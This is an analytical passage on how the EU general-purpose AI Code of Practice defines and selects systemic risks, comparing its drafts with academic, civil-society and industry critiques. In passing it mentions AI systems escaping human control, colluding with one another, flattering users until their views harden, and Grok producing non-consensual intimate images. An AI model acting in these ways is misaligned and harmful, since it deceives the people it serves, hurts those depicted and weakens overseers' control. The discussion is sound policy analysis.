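Some of the other traces, such as open-ended testing and monitoring after release, apply only once a provider has selected a risk. For monitoring, the Code suggests searching software repositories and known malware. That could well uncover a hidden coding flaw, but the Code would not require a provider to monitor for the flaw specifically unless the provider had already identified it as a systemic risk.

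The drafters gave no reason for dropping novelty and visibility. They called explaining their reasoning a central priority for the second draft, but their note on this part mentions neither term and presents the new considerations as the main change. In their notes to the third draft, they explain only why they removed the practice-oriented tests. Survey respondents may have objected to the two dimensions, but the AI Office had promised to keep their responses confidential. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as those to fundamental rights. That dispute was about which harms matter, so it does not explain the change either.

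A plausible explanation is that novelty and visibility make poor criteria. Fast harm is usually worse than slow harm of the same size because there is less time to respond, but novelty does not make harm worse in the same way. Chemical weapons are more than a century old, and a novelty criterion would have added little to the case for including them. The explanation is weaker for visibility, because a hidden harm can continue for longer and reach more people before anyone acts. "Difficult to detect" would also have fitted naturally beside "difficult or impossible to reverse".

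### The AI Office's notice

The AI Office raised a more basic doubt about the list in a notice in the second draft. Systemic risk is a fundamental concept of the AI Act, and the AI Office wrote that it must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The lists of risks and some of the considerations might therefore "ultimately be better placed" in the AI Office's guidelines.

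If two providers release similar models with the same coding flaw and only one has signed the Code, Article 55 still imposes the same duty on both. If the Code's criteria determined what counts as a systemic risk, signing a voluntary document would change what the law requires.

The adopted text partly addresses this concern. All three essential characteristics now refer to Article 3(65). The third draft had instead paraphrased the definition and explained "significant impact" as large-scale negative effects, without mentioning the Union market. But the list stayed in the Code, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which address all providers, do not adopt the six contributing characteristics. A provider that has not signed the Code can use those characteristics but has not committed to doing so.

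## Does the list pick out the right risks?

Researchers describe many more risks as systemic than the four that every signatory must assess. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched three academic databases for work on large-scale risks from AI. Three reviewers independently screened 1,781 documents by title and abstract and kept 86. The team used these to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk. The table sorts the categories by their place in the adopted Code, though some matches are approximate.

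| Place in the adopted Code | Categories in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Largely within the four specified risks | Control; warfare (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) |
| Partly within them | Security (cyber-attacks, but not arms races); democracy and information (deliberate manipulation, but not honest error) |
| Mainly among the examples in Appendix 1.1 | Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; concentration of power |
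| No direct entry as a risk | Failures of governance; irreversible change to society |

Most of the categories in the table fall outside the compulsory four, and those are where to expect objections. The comparison doesn't show that the drafters chose badly, however. Uuk and colleagues quote the Act's definition but use "systemic" for large-scale societal risks in general, so their taxonomy can include risks that aren't specific to frontier capabilities. They also record what other researchers have written without judging how plausible it is.

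### Harm from interaction and wide use

In banking, "systemic" describes how institutions affect one another. During the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others across the financial system, and economists later defined systemic risk as the breakdown of a whole system rather than of its parts. The first shock can come from inside or outside the system. A small bank that owes money to many others may be more dangerous than a large one that few depend on.

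Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh apply this history to AI in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, which they published at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability. They argue that the AI Act looks in the wrong place when it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems they derive four criteria:

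- *Scale and scope*: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- *Collective harm*: the damage exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.
- *Irreversibility*: the damage may be lasting or permanent.
- *Complexity*: interactions make the harm spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Of the four criteria, the Code's list covers scale (through market impact, propagation and reach-dependence), irreversibility and the cascading part of complexity. None of its characteristics corresponds to the fourth, collective harm. When courts can no longer trust documents, for example, the loss falls on nobody in particular, unlike the losses of a thousand people who each receive a false answer, which can be added up. In the Code, only the broad type "risks to society as a whole" points towards harm of this kind. The list also includes high velocity, asymmetric impact and the link to capabilities,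 which match none of the four criteria.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four levels at which the risk can arise:

- *Single model*: hundreds of applications depend on one model, so its bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- *Several models*: models trained on similar data fail together, for instance when trading systems all sell at the same moment.
- *Model and platform*: a platform spreads what a model produces. The chatbot Grok, for example, generated intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X.
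- *Model and institution*: a police force relies on predictions that reproduce the biases in its old records.

The Code is best suited to risks from a single model, because each provider assesses its own model. Appendix 1.3 lists collusion, poor coordination and other interactions between AI models among the sources of risk, so providers should consider them, but they cannot see much of what happens at their competitors. If three rival coding models all omitted the same login check because they had learned from the same public code, each provider would see the omission only in its own model.

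How much the Act excludes depends on what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh consider three readings. If the whole category of risk had to be absent from older models, hardly anything would qualify, since older models can already give some help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. If the risk only had to involve an ability that advanced models possess, such as writing text, a great deal would qualify. They would prefer this second reading but conclude that the law supports a third, intermediate one, which requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

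They apply this reading to three harms and compare the result with their own criteria and with the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Yes, by name | Yes, despite mixed evidence | Yes |
| Hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) | Only where a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful | Generally yes |
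| Climate and environmental damage | Arguably, through its effects on health and rights | Yes, because advanced models use disproportionate energy | Yes |

On discrimination, some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with model size in the Llama and GPT families. Hallucinations become rarer as models improve. The paper cites Chelli and colleagues, who found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. It sees only a narrow case for counting hallucinations as a systemic risk, which is that better models may make their errors more convincing.

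The verdicts on discrimination and hallucinations are hard to reconcile. Because the evidence on bias is mixed, the case for treating discrimination as a systemic risk relies heavily on the claim that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. That claim applies equally to hallucinations. The four criteria also have no thresholds, and all three harms satisfy them, so they are probably better for describing systemic risks than for selecting them.

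The main reply to the objection is that Article 3(65) itself restricts systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the drafters of a voluntary code could not remove that restriction. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh largely accept this and mainly propose changes to the Act. They would remove the restriction from the definition and separately set which providers owe duties, for example by computing power, benchmark scores or company size. Small firms could then be exempt without implying that their models are harmless. They would also drop the condition about the Union market, because damage to dignity or democracy may have no clear economic effect. Until then, they would read "Union market" to include the fundamental rights that EU law builds into it.

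This is a convincing criticism of the Act. People have already used image models well behind the frontier to make sexualised fakes of real people. Much less of it applies to the Code, although the Act did not prevent the Code's drafters from adding collective harm to the contributing characteristics.

### Fundamental rights

The first two drafts made the assessment of large-scale discrimination compulsory, and the third made it optional. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had already complained that the first draft neglected current, evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of theoretical safety risks (CDT, 2024). CDT responded to the third draft a week after its publication with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

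CDT objected to what it saw as a double test, in which a model must first qualify as one with systemic risk and each risk must then also arise from the model's high-impact capabilities. A provider could therefore spread a familiar bias through hundreds of products and leave it unassessed because older models had the same bias. CDT wanted the Code to consider the scale of the impact instead. It added that some biases meet even the narrow capabilities test, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but became more prejudiced against it.

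The drafters had justified the change by saying that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to a joint letter from civil-society groups that CDT (2025) published, another explanation was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with those risks. This argument is reasonable for some harms. A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans knows its applicants and can compare approval rates for men and women, which the model's provider usually can't do.

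But the bank can't retrain the model either. CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not reach products outside the high-risk categories. Within those categories, a company must address only the risks that it can reduce through its own design or by supplying technical information.
- Only public authorities and some private firms have to assess the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights.
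- The Digital Services Act covers a model's provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital "gatekeepers", requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- Data-protection law applies to models case by case.

Companies further down the value chain also lack information. The appliedAI Institute for Europe pointed out that providers would send their risk documentation only to the AI Office, so these companies could not see how a provider reached its decisions. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, illustrate the problem with LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it only because the dataset was open to outsiders. When a provider keeps its training data private, outsiders often cannot check it for such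 material.

The adopted Code did not restore compulsory assessment of discrimination, but Appendix 1.1 still lists discrimination among its examples. The examples now also include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power, which are not in the third draft's optional list as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduce it. Rights also appear in two other places. The sources of systemic risk that Samwald and colleagues list include discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Their description of harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

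A provider can still reject discrimination as a candidate. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh doubt that providers will give such risks much attention in practice. OpenAI's public framework addresses only the four specified risks, which supports their doubt, though it is only one company's document.

This objection is largely right. The Act does not make every risk to rights a systemic one, but its definition names fundamental rights, and mixed evidence about bias is a reason to assess that risk. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly accepts, in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice*, that the Act limits the Code, but argues that the Act left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection.

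### Slow, accumulating harm

High velocity and asymmetric impact fit an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid better than they fit the systemic risks from AI that Uuk and colleagues found in the literature, which rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. They cite 2024 work by Kasirzadeh, one of their co-authors, on a "perfect storm" in which several risks accumulate and together destabilise society.

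Fabricated images could make people doubt genuine news, while automation leaves some regions poorer and officials come to rely on models they cannot check. Each problem might look manageable alone, but together they could weaken the institutions that normally contain a crisis, so that a disputed election does lasting damage. A provider looking for harm caused quickly by a few actors might dismiss all three.

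Appendix 1.2 gives only limited support to this worry. Loss of trust in news has four of the six contributing characteristics, since it grows with both model capability and reach, can lead to further harm and is hard to reverse. It lacks high velocity and asymmetric impact because it happens slowly and results from millions of small acts. An engineered pandemic has perhaps five. The possible exception is dependence on reach, which matters less because a single user may be enough to cause a pandemic. The Code does not score the characteristics, so a difference of one should not decide how either risk is classified.

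Velocity and asymmetry also don't explain why discrimination was removed from the compulsory list, because the second draft already included both considerations and still kept discrimination there. A more likely cause is a narrower reading of "specific", as CDT suspected.

The objection is stronger against the four specified risks. METR's template describes them as risks that could have cascading effects, have asymmetric impact or be difficult to contain, which fits sudden disasters better than gradual decline. There are exceptions, since people could lose control of AI systems slowly and a manipulation campaign could last for years. But the Code limits harmful manipulation to "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so the specified risk probably does not cover a model that flatters its users and gradually hardens their opinions without anyone intending it.

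Speed also deserves some weight, because fast harm leaves less time to respond. A more serious difficulty for slow harm is that each provider assesses only the risks from its own model, and removing velocity and asymmetry from the list would not change that. If ten models contribute equally to a decline in public trust, every provider might honestly conclude that its own contribution is too small to be significant.

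### Speculative risks and open criteria

Some industry critics thought the drafters had included too much. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft from a company that hosts openly shared AI models, criticised the "over-representation of remote and speculative risks". It argued that loss of control had no clear definition and that automated AI research was at most a factor in other risks. It was more concerned about unintended harm from immature products used at enormous scale, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code. This resembles the coding flaw that none of the four specified risks clearly covers, so the complaint about missing risks is fair.

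It proposed three categories based on how harm arises: careless use of AI in critical settings, weaknesses in information security that come with scale, and deliberate abuse on a larger scale. Independent researchers would lead the study of these risks, and providers would mainly supply information and apply the findings.

By the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to be compulsory. The company wanted the other three specified risks to become optional at least until the next review. It worried that, without agreed scientific methods, a large company could still produce test results that looked relevant, while a small open developer would have no established way to show that it had taken enough care. Hugging Face also doubted the drafters' expectation that the duties would reach only a few companies, because small teams were increasingly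 building frontier models.

Microsoft made a narrower request. Its German subsidiary sent a submission to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory list. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, is hard to measure in the model alone, and already falls under the Act's Article 5 ban on manipulative techniques. The drafters kept manipulation on the list.

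Critics heard this same argument about finished products as a reason for making discrimination optional. It doesn't distinguish discrimination from persuasion, because both risks depend on the product and researchers can test for some forms of both in the model itself. The drafters could answer that persuasion increases with capability more clearly than bias does, but that answer depends on whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, not on who is best placed to act.

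The objection that some of the risks are "speculative" is the weakest of these. A risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small, and the Code calls for precaution in such cases. When Hugging Face called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, it was also judging by the models of 2024 and early 2025. AI agents have become much more capable since then, and the description no longer holds. Hugging Face's point about the cost to small developers is still relevant, but it is a reason to share tests and simplify compliance rather than to drop the risks.

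Legal scholars have raised the opposite problem, that the concept of systemic risk is too open. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and so leaves private companies to decide much of what it means. In a paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis examines unclear terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" and asks whether providers will exploit them. Hugging Face also objected that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.

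The case for flexibility is that precise criteria would soon be out of date. A numerical threshold for "rapidly" might suit cyber-attacks but not epidemics, and a complete list written in 2025 could not include harms nobody had yet imagined. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the drafters recommended keeping the Code current through regular reviews (for example, every two years), emergency updates in rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office.

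However, flexible criteria disadvantage risks outside the compulsory four, such as discrimination, slow social damage and widespread software failure. A provider that decides not to add one of these risks to its list avoids the work of assessing it further, unless the AI Office challenges the decision. Providers therefore have a reason to leave a risk out when vague criteria make it unclear whether the risk qualifies.
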